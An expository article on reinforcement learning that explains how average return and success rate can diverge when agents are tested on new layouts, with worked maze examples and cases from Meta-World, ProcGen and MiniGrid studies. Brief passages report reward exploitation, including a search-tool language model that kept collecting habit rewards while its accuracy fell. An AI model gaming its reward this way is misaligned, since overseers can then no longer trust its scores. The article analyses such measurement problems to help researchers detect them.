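# Return and task success as measures of whether a reinforcement-learning agent generalises to new environment layouts

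## Layouts, episodes, return and success

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. The program is called the agent, the world it acts in is the environment, and the rule it uses to pick actions is its policy. The policy is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

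People who build reinforcement-learning agents usually want them to complete a task, such as finding the kitchen in a house or reaching the exit of a game level, rather than collect reward for its own sake. They also want the agent to succeed in houses and levels that it did not encounter in training, which is called generalisation. Researchers measure generalisation by how much reward the agent collects (return) and how often it completes the task (success), and these measures do not always agree.

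### One maze

*Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai et al., 2023) describes MiniGrid, a library of small grid worlds. In a MiniGrid maze, some tiles hold walls, one holds a green goal square, and the agent starts on an empty tile. At each step the agent receives an observation, often a view of only the nearby tiles, and picks one of seven actions. Only turning left, turning right and moving forward matter in a plain maze. The policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a when the agent observes s.

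An episode is one attempt at the maze. It terminates when the agent reaches the goal. If the agent is still wandering when the step count hits a time limit, the library cuts the episode off. The agent earns nothing along the way. *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the formula for the reward at the goal:

reward = 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ time limit)

With a limit of 100 steps, an agent that arrives after 20 steps earns 0.82 and one that arrives after 80 earns 0.28. An agent that never arrives earns 0.

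### Return and success

Return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. The version that most training algorithms maximise discounts later rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T

Here r_t is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the undiscounted sum may not exist if episodes can run forever, so researchers impose a time limit or a discount, and often both. Discounting also rewards speed, even where the designer did not ask for it. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game whose only reward is a fixed amount for the coin at the end of the level. They set γ to 0.999, and a very good player needs between 50 and 500 steps to reach the coin. A coin reached at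 step 50 keeps about 95% of its value in the training objective, and one reached at step 500 keeps about 61%. Published scores often leave out the discount and add up the rewards.

A layout is one configuration of an environment: in the example, one maze with its walls, start and goal. Many papers say "level", and the survey says "context". Nobody wants to know how an agent does on a single maze, so the usual quantity is average return over a distribution of layouts:

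R(π) = the expected value of G when p picks the layout c and π picks the actions

In practice this is an average over many episodes. Cobbe and colleagues used 10,000 for each point on their CoinRun graphs.

Success is also measured for each episode, as a yes or no. For the maze it is 1 if the agent reached the goal before the time limit and 0 otherwise, and the success rate is the average of these values across episodes. The criterion seems obvious for the maze, but for most tasks somebody has to choose it, for instance by deciding how close to the target a robot arm must leave an object. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, preferred success rate to average total reward partly because it does not depend on how a designer tuned the reward.

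The two measures are equivalent in the special case where completing the task gives a fixed reward, nothing else is rewarded and there is no discount. Average return is then the success rate times that reward. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) includes such a game, Frogs, a version of Frogger with a maximum score of 1, where an average score of 0.57 meant that the agent won 57% of the time. In the maze, by contrast, arrivals after 20 steps and after 80 steps both count as successes, but the faster one gets nearly three times the return.

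### How a generator makes layouts

Drawing thousands of mazes by hand is impractical, so researchers write a generator, a program that turns random numbers into layouts. For their version of Zelda, Justesen and colleagues generated a maze with a standard algorithm, removed some walls at random and put the player on a random empty tile. They then placed a key, an exit door and enemies far from the player. Across the four games in their study, the number of possible levels ranged from about 10⁸ at low difficulty to 10²⁴ at high difficulty.

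A computer generates random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. A layout seed therefore identifies a layout. CoinRun has 2³² layout seeds, roughly four billion. A seed can also determine a series of layouts. In MiniGrid's sample code, the user passes the seed 42 on the first reset and no seed afterwards, and each later reset continues the same random sequence.

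An evaluation on new layouts tests generalisation only across the features that the generator varies. For example, one of the sample generators in the MiniGrid paper places the agent at random but always puts the goal in the same corner. Even a million new seeds from that generator would test only new starting positions, with the goal always in the same place.

Seeds make it simple to separate training layouts from held-out ones, by updating the policy on one set of seeds and evaluating it on others. This separation was not always common practice. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, a plain-language account of the CoinRun work, likens scoring agents on their training environments to testing on the training set in ordinary machine learning. In the CoinRun experiments, an agent trained on a fixed set of levels met each one thousands to millions of times, which gave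 it ample opportunity to memorise them.

Some protocols train on a fixed set of layouts and evaluate on the full distribution, which includes the training layouts. This overlap rarely matters. With 500 training levels out of 2³², the chance of drawing one of them at evaluation is about one in 8.6 million. A difference in difficulty between training and test levels is more worrying. Cobbe and colleagues put only high-difficulty levels in their CoinRun test set to get a sharper signal, so a gap between training and held-out scores may partly reflect harder levels rather than unfamiliar ones.

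The evaluation is zero-shot if the agent gets no practice on the held-out layouts. *Explore-Go* (2024) describes the standard setting, in which training and test tasks come from the same distribution and the agent has no period of fine-tuning or adaptation. Other settings allow some practice. An earlier benchmark built on the Sonic games, for example, allowed a million steps of further training on the test levels. In a zero-shot evaluation, the agent's network weights stay fixed, but an agent with a memory can still remember what happened earlier in the episode, such as entering a dead end.

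### Two kinds of seed

Training also uses random numbers to set the network's initial weights and to sample the agent's actions as it explores. The training seed determines these numbers, and each training seed gives one run. Papers call both environment seeds and training seeds "seeds", so "500 seeds" may mean 500 mazes and "5 seeds" may mean five separately trained agents. Even "training seeds" can mean environment seeds, as when Cobbe and colleagues summarise another group's result by writing that generalisation improves with "the number of training seeds".

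The meaning of an error bar depends on whether the repeated runs use the same training levels. In their main CoinRun experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, repeating the experiment five times with fresh training sets each time. The spread across those repeats reflects randomness in both training and the choice of levels. When they compared network designs on 500 levels, they used the same 500 for all three runs, so the spread comes from the training seed alone and doesn't measure how much a different 500 levels would have changed the result.

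### The environments and methods that recur

Besides MiniGrid mazes, a handful of environments account for much of the evidence on return and success.

ProcGen is a suite of 16 simple video games, including CoinRun, with procedurally generated levels. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) recommend training on 200 levels in the easy setting or 500 in the hard one. They report average return per episode.

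*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) presents a space of two-dimensional physics puzzles in which the agent controls motors and thrusters to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. The agent receives +1 for success, −1 for touching red, and a small shaping reward (extra reward for progress towards the goal) for bringing the green and blue shapes closer together. Agents train on random levels, and the main score is the share of hand-made, held-out levels that they solve.

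Habitat is a simulator in which an agent must navigate to given coordinates in 3D scans of real houses. Savva, Kadian and colleagues (2019), in *Habitat*, count an episode as a success only if the agent issues a stop command within 0.2 metres of the target and within 500 actions. They test in houses that the agent did not see during training.

*Meta-World* (2019) introduced 50 manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or placing an object. Success is typically defined as coming within a few centimetres of the goal. The reward scale has since changed. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reward for solving the same pick-and-place task was about 1200 per step under the old reward function and is 10 under the new one.

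Many of the agents in this research learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between collecting experience with the current policy and updating the policy several times on that experience. It clips its objective so that changing an action's probability beyond a set limit, typically about 20%, brings no extra benefit. The updates use only the reward, not a separate success criterion.

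Domain randomisation means randomly varying the simulator during training so that the environment where the agent is later used falls within the range it has already seen. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) varied the appearance of simulated images in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, hoping that the real world would look like another variation. Applied to layouts, domain randomisation means drawing them from a broad, fixed distribution regardless of the agent's progress.

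### Four numbers for one agent

Scoring by return or by success, on training or on held-out layouts, gives four numbers for any agent.

| | Training layouts | Held-out layouts |
|---|---|---|
| **Return** | Average reward collected where the policy was learning; the usual training curve | Average reward collected on new layouts; the test score in ProcGen |
| **Success rate** | Share of episodes solved on familiar layouts | Share of episodes solved on new layouts; the main score in Kinetix |

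The generalisation gap is the training score minus the held-out score in the same row. Each measure has its own gap. A small gap does not necessarily mean that the agent performs well, because a policy acting at random will probably have a gap of zero, according to the survey. It therefore helps to know the random floor, which is the score of uniformly random actions on the same layouts. Justesen and colleagues put it at 0.22 out of a possible 6.87 in Zelda at full difficulty.

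People often complain that return keeps rising during a training run while success on new layouts has stalled. The return is usually the figure that the training software logs during the run, which comes from training layouts, while the success rate comes from a separate evaluation on held-out layouts. These figures belong in the top-left and bottom-right cells of the table, which differ in both measure and layouts, so either difference could explain the divergence.

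In an invented run in the 100-step maze, the agent starts by solving half of all mazes, familiar or new, and needs 60 steps on average when it succeeds. Each success earns an average return of 0.46, so its overall average is 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.23 on both familiar and new mazes. Later in training, its return on the training mazes has risen to 0.41, but its success rate on held-out mazes is still 50%. At least two different histories fit these figures.

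| | Early | Late, if the agent found shorter routes | Late, if it solved more training mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training return | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Held-out success | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Training success | 50% | 50% | 89% |
| Held-out return | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.23 |

If the agent found shorter routes, it now needs 20 steps where it used to need 60, in new mazes as well as old ones. This improvement generalised, but success rate does not measure route length. If the agent instead solved more training mazes, it now reaches the goal in 39 more of every hundred, but that gain did not carry over to new mazes. More training layouts might help the agent that improved only on familiar mazes, whereas the agent with shorter routes needs some incentive to attempt the mazes it still fails.

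The two histories have identical figures in the top two rows and differ only in the bottom two. Real runs can mix the effects, and then both missing numbers are needed to judge how much of the divergence comes from the measure and how much from the layouts. Collecting them takes little extra work, because the software that logs return on training layouts can also log success there, and the evaluation that counts successes on held-out layouts can also add up the rewards from the same episodes. All four figures should come from one frozen copy of the policy, since a training curve averages over episodes from a policy that was still changing.

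## How average return can rise without more successes

When the agent in the maze example found shorter routes, return and success diverged for reasons unrelated to the choice of layouts. An evaluator can isolate this kind of divergence by running two checkpoints (frozen copies of the policy from two points in training) on the same mazes and computing return and success from the same episodes. Any disagreement then comes from the measures themselves. The mazes can be training or held-out layouts, since the measures are calculated the same way for both.

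### Splitting return between successes and failures

Let p be the success rate, g the mean return of the successful episodes and b the mean return of the failed ones. Average return is then

J = p·g + (1 − p)·b

Write Δ for the later checkpoint's value minus the earlier one's, and a bar for the average of the two. For any product xy, the change is x̄Δy + ȳΔx, as multiplying out confirms. The change in p·g is therefore ḡΔp + p̄Δg, and the change in (1 − p)·b is (1 − p̄)Δb − b̄Δp. Adding them gives

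ΔJ = Δp(ḡ − b̄) + p̄Δg + (1 − p̄)Δb

The first term is the effect of having more or fewer successes, weighted by the average gap in return between a success and a failure. The second is the effect of successes earning higher returns, and the third is the effect of failures earning higher returns. Only Δp changes the success rate. The split is exact, but it needs at least one success and one failure at each checkpoint, because otherwise g or b is undefined.

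Take the MiniGrid reward again, with its 1 − 0.9 × (fraction of the time limit used) for a success and nothing for a failure, and suppose the agent becomes much faster but less reliable:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate (p) | 60% | 50% |
| Average share of the time limit used by successes | 50% | 10% |
| Mean return of successes (g) | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Mean return of failures (b) | 0 | 0 |
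| Average return (J) | 0.33 | 0.455 |

Return has risen by 0.125. The lost successes lowered it by 0.1 × 0.73 = 0.073, and the faster successes raised it by 0.55 × 0.36 = 0.198. The third term is zero. The success rate could have fallen to 36% before return dropped back to 0.33.

Under this reward, each success gives a return between 0.1 and 1, so average return is never higher than the success rate and never lower than a tenth of it. An average return of 0.455 is compatible with any success rate from 45.5% to 100%. But an agent with an average return above 0.6 must solve more than 60% of its mazes, however fast it is.

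The split is only arithmetic, and its second term can be positive even when no route has become shorter. Suppose half the mazes are easy and take 20 of the 100 allowed steps, and half are hard and take 80. An agent that solves them all has a success rate of 100% and a mean return on solved mazes, g, of 0.55. If it then loses the ability to solve the hard ones, g rises to 0.82 and the second term is about +0.20. Overall return still falls, from 0.55 to 0.41, because the first term is negative and larger in size. Comparing g only on mazes that the agent solved at both checkpoints avoids mistaking this change for an improvement.

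### What speed is worth

In MiniGrid, each step lowers a successful agent's return by 0.9 divided by the time limit, so the limit determines how much speed affects return. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) works through an example from DoorKey-8x8, where the agent must pick up a key and unlock a door on its way to the goal. With a limit of 640 steps, a direct route of 18 steps earns 0.9747 and a detour of 28 steps earns 0.9606. Because ten extra steps lower the return by only 0.014, average return nearly equals success rate for any agent that goes fairly straight to the goal.

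An agent that wanders can raise its return substantially by reaching the goal faster. An agent that stumbles on the goal after 320 of the 640 steps earns 0.55, and one that needs 64 steps earns 0.91. These are the two values of g in the example above. Greater speed can therefore hide a fall in the success rate mainly while the agent is still learning to reach the goal without wandering.

The penalty for each step also varies between tasks. *StructRL* (2026) uses limits of 360 steps for a smaller DoorKey grid, 270 for one family of tasks and 288 for another, so ten wasted steps reduce the return by between 0.025 and 0.033. An average return over several MiniGrid tasks combines these different penalties.

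Sometimes the policy with the highest return is not the one with the most successes. Walking into lava in MiniGrid ends the episode with zero reward, the same as running out of time, as *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* explains. Suppose an agent with a 100-step limit has a safe route that always reaches the goal in 80 steps. It also has a shortcut that takes 10 steps but runs past lava that it can't see in time, and it dies there half the time. The safe route earns 0.28 and the shortcut earns 0.5 × 0.91 = 0.455 on average. More training will not cure this agent of the shortcut, which really is the better choice under that reward. (An agent can also pursue a wrong goal under a correct reward, which is a different problem.)

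A designer can penalise failure more heavily. The experiments in *Topological Experience Replay* (2022) replace the MiniGrid reward with −1 for every step and a bonus equal to the time limit for reaching the goal. The purpose was to stop the reward depending on how many steps have passed, which an agent cannot tell from the current state. With a limit of 100 steps, a success at step 50 earns 51, a success at step 10 earns 91 and a failure earns −100. The two checkpoints in the table would score −9.4 and −4.5, so return would still rise as success fell. However, success could fall only to 47%, instead of 36%, before return dropped back to its earlier level.

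These differences matter when researchers use return to choose between policies. Lillo and Cheney (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, trained agents on a sequence of MiniGrid tasks and evaluated them by success rate to keep the tasks comparable. Their method also stores an archive of competent policies for each task and scores those policies by mean return. By that score, the faster but less reliable policy in the table would rank higher.

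### Failures that earn more

MiniGrid's standard reward is zero when the agent fails. Many other reward functions give some reward for a failed attempt, usually so that a struggling agent has something to learn from.

In an invented maze, an agent starts each episode 20 tiles from the goal. It earns 1 for reaching the goal, plus 0.05 for each tile closer it finishes, so a success earns 2. Early in training, the agent succeeds half the time, and its failed episodes end 18 tiles from the goal, earning 0.1 each. Later, it still succeeds half the time, but its failed episodes end 2 tiles from the goal, earning 0.9 each. Average return has risen from 1.05 to 1.45 with no change in the success rate.

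Whether ending closer to the goal counts as progress depends on how the designer measured distance. An agent with a short remaining path was probably about to arrive, but one that is close only in a straight line may be stuck behind a wall with most of the route still ahead.

Partial credit for sub-tasks has a similar effect. In SearchGrid, another environment in *StructRL*, the agent must visit several cells in a fixed order and receives a reward of 1 only at the last one. Suppose there are five cells and each gives a reward of 0.2 instead. An agent that completes 20% of its episodes and reaches only the first cell in the rest has an average return of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. If its failed episodes later reach the fourth cell, average return rises to 0.84 while the success rate stays at 20%. The agent has learned a good deal of the task, but the success rate does not reflect this.

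*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a real case in which a language model that answers questions with a search tool received rewards for correct answers and, separately, for good habits such as basing answers on retrieved text. The model received the habit rewards even when its answer was wrong. Between steps 500 and 1,000 of training, accuracy on held-out questions fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%, while the training score, which had been rising, stood at about 0.50. Accuracy and the training score are different measures and were taken on different questions, so the habit rewards may not explain the whole divergence. To fix the problem, Verma multiplied the habit rewards by a factor that is zero for a completely wrong answer.

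Return also rises when an agent incurs fewer penalties. An agent that solves 40% of the Kinetix puzzles (+1 each) and touches red in all the others (−1 each) has an average return of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, ignoring the small shaping reward. If it learns to avoid red and instead runs out of time on the puzzles it can't solve, its return rises to 0.4. The agent is then safer, which may be worth having, but it solves no more puzzles than before. This can't happen with MiniGrid's lava, because dying there and running out of time both give a return of zero.

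A penalty for each step can give a quicker failure a higher return. If the environment had lava and used the −1-per-step reward described above, an agent that fell in at step 10 would lose 10 points, while an agent that searched until the time limit would lose 100. An agent that was unlikely to find the goal would raise its return by going into the lava.

### Large scores on a few easy layouts

Average return gives more weight to layouts with larger rewards. For example, suppose an agent is tested on ten layouts. Nine give a reward of 1 for success, and the tenth contains coins worth up to 20 in total. At an earlier checkpoint, the agent solves five of the ordinary layouts and the coin layout, where it collects 10, so its average return is 1.5 and its success rate is 60%. At a later checkpoint, it solves only three ordinary layouts but collects all 20 on the coin layout. Its average return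 rises to 2.3, while its success rate falls to 40%.

Both this and faster routes raise g in the split, so the split alone cannot show which one occurred. Dividing each layout's score by the maximum for that layout reveals the difference, as the normalised average falls from 0.55 to 0.40.

Unequal rewards can affect learning as well as measurement. In *Meta-World*, Yu, Quillen and colleagues kept the rewards for all 50 robot tasks on a common scale from 0 to 10, because an algorithm learning several tasks at once may otherwise favour the ones with large rewards. The same could happen between layouts of a single task if some give much larger rewards than others.

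### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Extra reward for progress can change what the agent should do. If a maze pays for each step towards the goal and charges nothing for steps away, an agent can earn an unlimited amount by walking back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping rewards avoid this. The designer picks a potential Φ(s), a number for each state s that expresses how promising it is, and pays

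F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a move from state s to state s′, with the same γ as in the return. The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and pays the gain back when it returns.

The proof comes from adding up the payments over an episode. The discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero wherever an episode properly ends, the first part vanishes. If the episode never ends, γᵀ shrinks to zero and the first part vanishes again, as long as the potentials are bounded. What remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to every policy's expected return from a given start, and the best policy stays the best.

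Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. For any shaping reward that lacks this form, there is some environment in which no policy that is optimal with the shaping reward added is optimal for the original task. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to agents that also earn a bonus for keeping their actions random. For these agents, if the size of the bonus is fixed, two rewards share an optimal policy exactly when they differ by a potential-based term.

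The theorem shows that potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies by return, so the lava shortcut would remain optimal after any amount of such shaping. The ranking by return can still differ from the ranking by success.

Time limits create a further gap between the theorem and reported scores. The progress reward in the 20-tile maze is potential-based, with Φ equal to −0.05 times the distance to the goal and no discount. Over an episode, the reward adds up to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). Φ is zero at the goal, but when the time limit cuts off an episode 2 tiles short, Φ(s_T) is −0.1. The agent then keeps 0.9 of shaping reward, compared with 0.1 for ending 18 tiles away. This is why return could rise from 1.05 to 1.45 with no new successes, even though the shaping reward is potential-based.

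One correction is to set the potential to zero at the cutoff as well. The last shaping reward then brings the shaping total to exactly 1 in every episode. The return is 2 for a success and 1 for a failure, so average return is 1.5 at both checkpoints, as it should be when the success rate is unchanged.

The leftover credit may also distort learning, depending on the training algorithm. Some implementations treat the cutoff as an interruption and estimate what the agent would have earned had it continued. The theorem can still apply to that objective, though the logged return will include the leftover credit. Other implementations treat the cutoff as a true ending, which rewards the agent for finishing near the goal without reaching it.

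Logging undiscounted return can also be misleading. With the same potential and γ = 0.99, an agent standing still 20 tiles from the goal receives −0.99 + 1 = 0.01 per step. Over 100 steps, this adds 1.0 to the undiscounted return, which equals the reward for reaching the goal. Standing still has no lasting advantage under the discounted objective, but a graph of undiscounted return would show one. Logging the task reward separately from the shaping reward is safer.

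Shaping can also give a perfect agent a low return. LeMaitre and Perche (2026), in *Spacetime Emergence in the Memory of a Learning Agent*, trained agents to move a simulated quantum detector across a 301 × 301 grid to its centre, where its measurements share the most information with those of a second, fixed detector. The shared information is scaled to a maximum of 1, and at each step the agent receives the value at its new position minus 1. It also gains 0.02 if the move did not reduce the information, loses 0.05 if it did, and loses 0.2 for trying to leave the grid. Reaching the centre ends the episode but earns no bonus.

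The 0.02 and 0.05 reward terms are not potential-based, but an agent can't gain by walking back and forth, because lowering the information and then restoring it loses 0.03. After training, LeMaitre and Perche ran each of five agents for 1,000 episodes from random starting cells. All five reached the centre every time, in about 104 steps on average, with a mean return of about −77.

That return is consistent with success, because nearly every step has a negative reward and even a successful trip usually has a negative total. An agent that spent all 4,000 permitted steps in the least informative part of the grid would score around −3,900. The agents' routes were also close to the shortest possible, which average about 100 steps because a diagonal move counts as one. The grid never changed, so the result isn't evidence about new layouts, but it shows that a return means little without the returns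 of a good and a bad policy for comparison.

### How Meta-World separates reward from success

Meta-World's robot tasks need a reward at every step, because an untrained arm would almost never open a drawer or place an object by chance. Yu, Quillen and colleagues built each reward from parts, which cover reaching, grasping and placing in tasks that involve picking up an object and placing it. They scored agents by a separate success criterion because, as *Meta-World* explains, reward values are "not directly indicative" of how successful a policy is.

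A failed episode can earn a higher return than a successful one, as an invented example shows. Suppose that an episode lasts 250 steps, continues after the task is complete, and gives 10 points for every step in which the task is solved. An arm that hovers in a half-finished position worth 5 points a step collects 1,250 points. Another arm earns 1 point a step for 150 steps, then solves the task and earns 10 points for each of the remaining 100 steps, for a total of 1,150. If most episodes were like these, successes would earn less on average than failures (ḡ − b̄ would be negative), and additional successes would lower average return.

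McLean and colleagues describe how Meta-World's designers arrived at its two sets of reward functions. The designers based the first set on a single script for picking up an object and carrying it over a wall. In this script, the gripper followed fixed stages in which it moved above the object, descended, closed, lifted, travelled to the goal and lowered. For other tasks, the designers removed the unneeded stages. This worked reasonably well for some tasks. For others, optimising the reward never produced a policy with a high success rate, so longer training on the same reward would not have helped.

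The second set mostly uses a separate reward function for each of the 50 tasks. The designers wanted PPO to reach a high success rate on each task within 20 million steps, without rewarding motions that the success criterion did not require, such as lifting the arm to clear an obstacle that might not be there. Each function combines several conditions, such as the gripper being close to the object, and each condition contributes a value that rises smoothly to 1 as the arm satisfies it. Once satisfied, a condition has no further influence on what the arm should do. PPO reached a success rate of about 90% on at least 45 of the 50 tasks, though the designers found it hard to meet all their aims at once.

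McLean and colleagues then trained the same algorithms under both sets of rewards and compared their success rates on a group of ten tasks:

| Algorithm | First reward set | Second reward set |
|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.4% | 84.9% |
| PaCo | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| MOORE | 61.4% | 83.2% |

The tasks and success criteria were the same, so the choice of reward made a large difference to how often the agents succeeded. The first rewards also varied much more in scale from task to task, and McLean and colleagues think the second set did better largely because it made future reward easier for the algorithms to predict. The result therefore doesn't show that the first rewards encouraged the wrong behaviour.

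### The Door-Open case

Cho and colleagues report a direct conflict between return and success on a Meta-World task. Their method, PPL, learns from comparisons between pairs of short recordings of the robot arm. To decide which recording in each pair was better, they used a separate model trained until it solved the task every time. They compared PPL with three other methods on six tasks, using four collections of recordings.

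On Door-Open, PPL had the highest return but a relatively low success rate. A rival method called P-IQL succeeded more often with every collection:

| Collection of recordings | PPL success | P-IQL success |
|---|---|---|
| One source policy, many comparisons | 39.3% | 47.7% |
| One source policy, few comparisons | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| Mixed source policies, many comparisons | 25.8% | 32.0% |
| Mixed source policies, few comparisons | 34.3% | 44.1% |

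PPL isn't generally a weak method, since it had the highest success rate on Bin-Picking with all four collections, reaching 83.5% with the first against P-IQL's 62.0%. But a researcher who ranked the methods by return on Door-Open would have picked PPL over a method that opened the door more often.

Cho and colleagues attribute the conflict to an imprecise reward function that a policy can exploit. This is plausible, since a policy could collect a lot of reward by handling the door without opening it far enough. But they did not test the explanation, and PPL trained only on comparisons from a model that had learned from the reward, not on the reward directly.

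Another explanation is that PPL opened the door sooner when it succeeded. The recordings Cho and colleagues collected last 250 steps each and continue after a success, when the reward is high. If the evaluation episodes also continued after the door was open, an early success would earn much more reward than a late one, and PPL could have had the highest return without exploiting anything. The table also gives each method's best success rate during training, which may not have occurred at the same time as its highest return.

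Comparing g and b between two methods, as between two checkpoints, would help decide between the explanations here. If PPL's failed episodes earned more than P-IQL's, it was collecting reward without opening the door. If its successful episodes earned more, it was probably opening the door faster. Cho and colleagues publish return only as an average over all episodes, so their published results don't allow this comparison.

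## What a success rate measures and what it leaves out

On Door-Open, anyone who mainly wants the door opened can set return aside and compare success rates. Packer and colleagues made a general case for doing this when they tested how well agents cope with changes to six simulated control tasks. They counted an episode as a success if the agent

- balanced a pole on a cart for at least 195 time steps,
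- pushed a car to a hilltop within 110 steps,
- swung a two-link pendulum called Acrobot up to a set height within 80 steps,
- kept a single pendulum within 60 degrees of vertical for the last 100 steps of a 200-step episode, or
- walked 20 metres, for two simulated robots called HalfCheetah and Hopper.

They argued that success criteria do not depend on reward shaping or on which version of an environment a researcher uses. Two versions of HalfCheetah, for example, can have different reward functions hidden in their code. They also argued that measuring success keeps comparisons fair when the environment changes. A heavier torso alters how much energy the robot uses, and therefore its reward, but the robot still has to walk the same 20 metres.

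### How far the argument holds

A success rate doesn't depend on how the reward was shaped, which is an advantage when scoring a finished policy. In *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*, Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2025) rebuilt Meta-World in a faster simulator with a different robot arm and retuned the reward function of every task. Their returns of around 1,000 per episode therefore can't sensibly be compared with anyone else's, but their success rates at least count the same kind of event.

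An agent scored by success rate still learns from the reward, so a low success rate can reflect a poor reward function rather than a poor algorithm, as the two sets of Meta-World rewards showed.

Three of the six criteria are also thresholds on return. The pole task gives a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up, so balancing for 195 steps means a return of at least 195. The car and Acrobot tasks give a reward of −1 for each step, so success means a return of at least about −110 for the car and −80 for Acrobot. Packer and colleagues stated the criteria in time steps, so they would still apply if someone added shaping rewards. With the current rewards, the success rate on these tasks can be calculated from a list of returns, but it leaves out some of the detail in that list. For example, it counts a car that reaches the hilltop after 111 steps as a failure, just like one that never reaches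 it in the 200 steps allowed.

The same success criterion can be harder to meet in some environments than in others. Packer and colleagues point out that a very light, long pole is harder to balance. In the randomised version of their car task, the force of each push ranged from half to five times the default. With the weakest pushes, even an agent that drives perfectly may be unable to reach the hilltop in 110 steps. Similarly, a 100-step limit leaves less room for error in a maze with an 80-step route than in one with a 20-step route. When the success rate falls from one set of layouts to another, it helps to know how often a planner with a full map would succeed on each.

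Success rates also share a scale across tasks, which let Packer and colleagues average them over six tasks whose rewards have little in common. PPO with a simple network averaged 78% success on fixed environments, 71% when trained and tested on randomly varied ones, and 48% on environments unlike those in training. Such averages can hide large differences between tasks. On Hopper alone, the three figures were 86%, 40% and 10%.

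### Rankings that reverse

For *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning*, a master's thesis from 2022, Yanick Schraner trained a separate agent on each of 18 MiniGrid environments and then tested every agent on all 18. The total mean return is the sum of an agent's 18 average returns. Four of the agents show how far it can diverge from the number of environments solved:

| Environment used for training | Total mean return | Environments solved |
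|---|---|---|
| Empty-6x6 | 3.25 | 28% (5 of 18) |
| DoorKey-8x8 | 1.0 | 44% (8 of 18) |
| FourRooms | 2.41 | 56% (10 of 18) |
| Empty-16x16 | 0.02 | 6% (1 of 18) |

The Empty-6x6 agent earned a much higher return than the DoorKey-8x8 agent but solved fewer environments. It collected most of its return in the Empty family, which consists of bare rooms with a goal square, while the DoorKey-8x8 agent had some success in a wider range of environments.

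An environment counted as solved if the agent's average return over 100 episodes was above zero. This threshold was very low because every success in MiniGrid earns a positive return, so one success in 100 episodes was enough. The Empty-16x16 agent counted as solving one environment with a total return of 0.02, which two quick successes could produce.

The percentages therefore count environments rather than episodes, so they are not true success rates. The published figures do limit what the true rates could be, because an agent's success rate cannot be lower than its average return, and it has no successes in an environment it did not solve. Across all 18 environments, the Empty-6x6 agent's success rate is between 3.25 ÷ 18 = 18% and 5 ÷ 18 = 28%, and the DoorKey-8x8 agent's is between 6% and 44%. These ranges overlap, so either agent could have the higher success rate. The agents were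 small networks trained for 10 million steps each, so the example shows how rankings can reverse, but not what current agents can do.

Joshi and colleagues provide a newer reversal that does use success rates. They compared PPO with GRPO, a variant that does without PPO's learned estimate of future reward. Both trained on ten Meta-World tasks, with object and goal positions changing every episode, and then on all 50 tasks:

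| | PPO success | GRPO success | PPO return | GRPO return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks | 87–88% | 88–94% | 1,033 | 916 |
| 50 tasks | 61–65% | 73–76% | 818 | 917 |

The success figures are 95% intervals over ten runs. GRPO succeeded more often but had a lower return on ten tasks, and it was ahead on both measures on 50 tasks. Joshi and colleagues don't explain why the two measures gave different rankings on ten tasks. GRPO's agents may have finished more slowly, or brought the object to the goal and then let it drift away, which would still have counted as success.

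### At any moment or at the last step

Joshi and colleagues count an episode as a success if the object comes within a set distance of its goal at any point. Tian, Celik and Neumann (2025), in *Chunking the Critic*, also tested agents on Meta-World, but they required the success condition to hold at the last step, because they wanted a test closer to real use. Write d_t for the object's distance from the goal at step t, ε for the permitted distance and T for the last step. For tasks that involve moving an object to a goal, the two criteria are:

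any-time success: d_t < ε for at least one step t

final-step success: d_T < ε

Suppose that in 100 episodes a robot arm leaves the object at the goal 60 times, pushes it through the goal and out the other side 25 times, and never gets it there in the remaining 15. Its success rate is 85% by the any-time criterion and 60% by the final-step criterion. On the same episodes, the any-time rate is always at least as high as the final-step rate.

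The choice between final-step and any-time success also affects whether return and success appear to diverge. If further training teaches this arm to stop overshooting, its final-step success rises towards 85%. Return also rises if the arm is rewarded for every step it spends at the goal. Any-time success stays at 85%, so a researcher using that measure would see return improve without any new successes, even though the arm had learned something most users would want.

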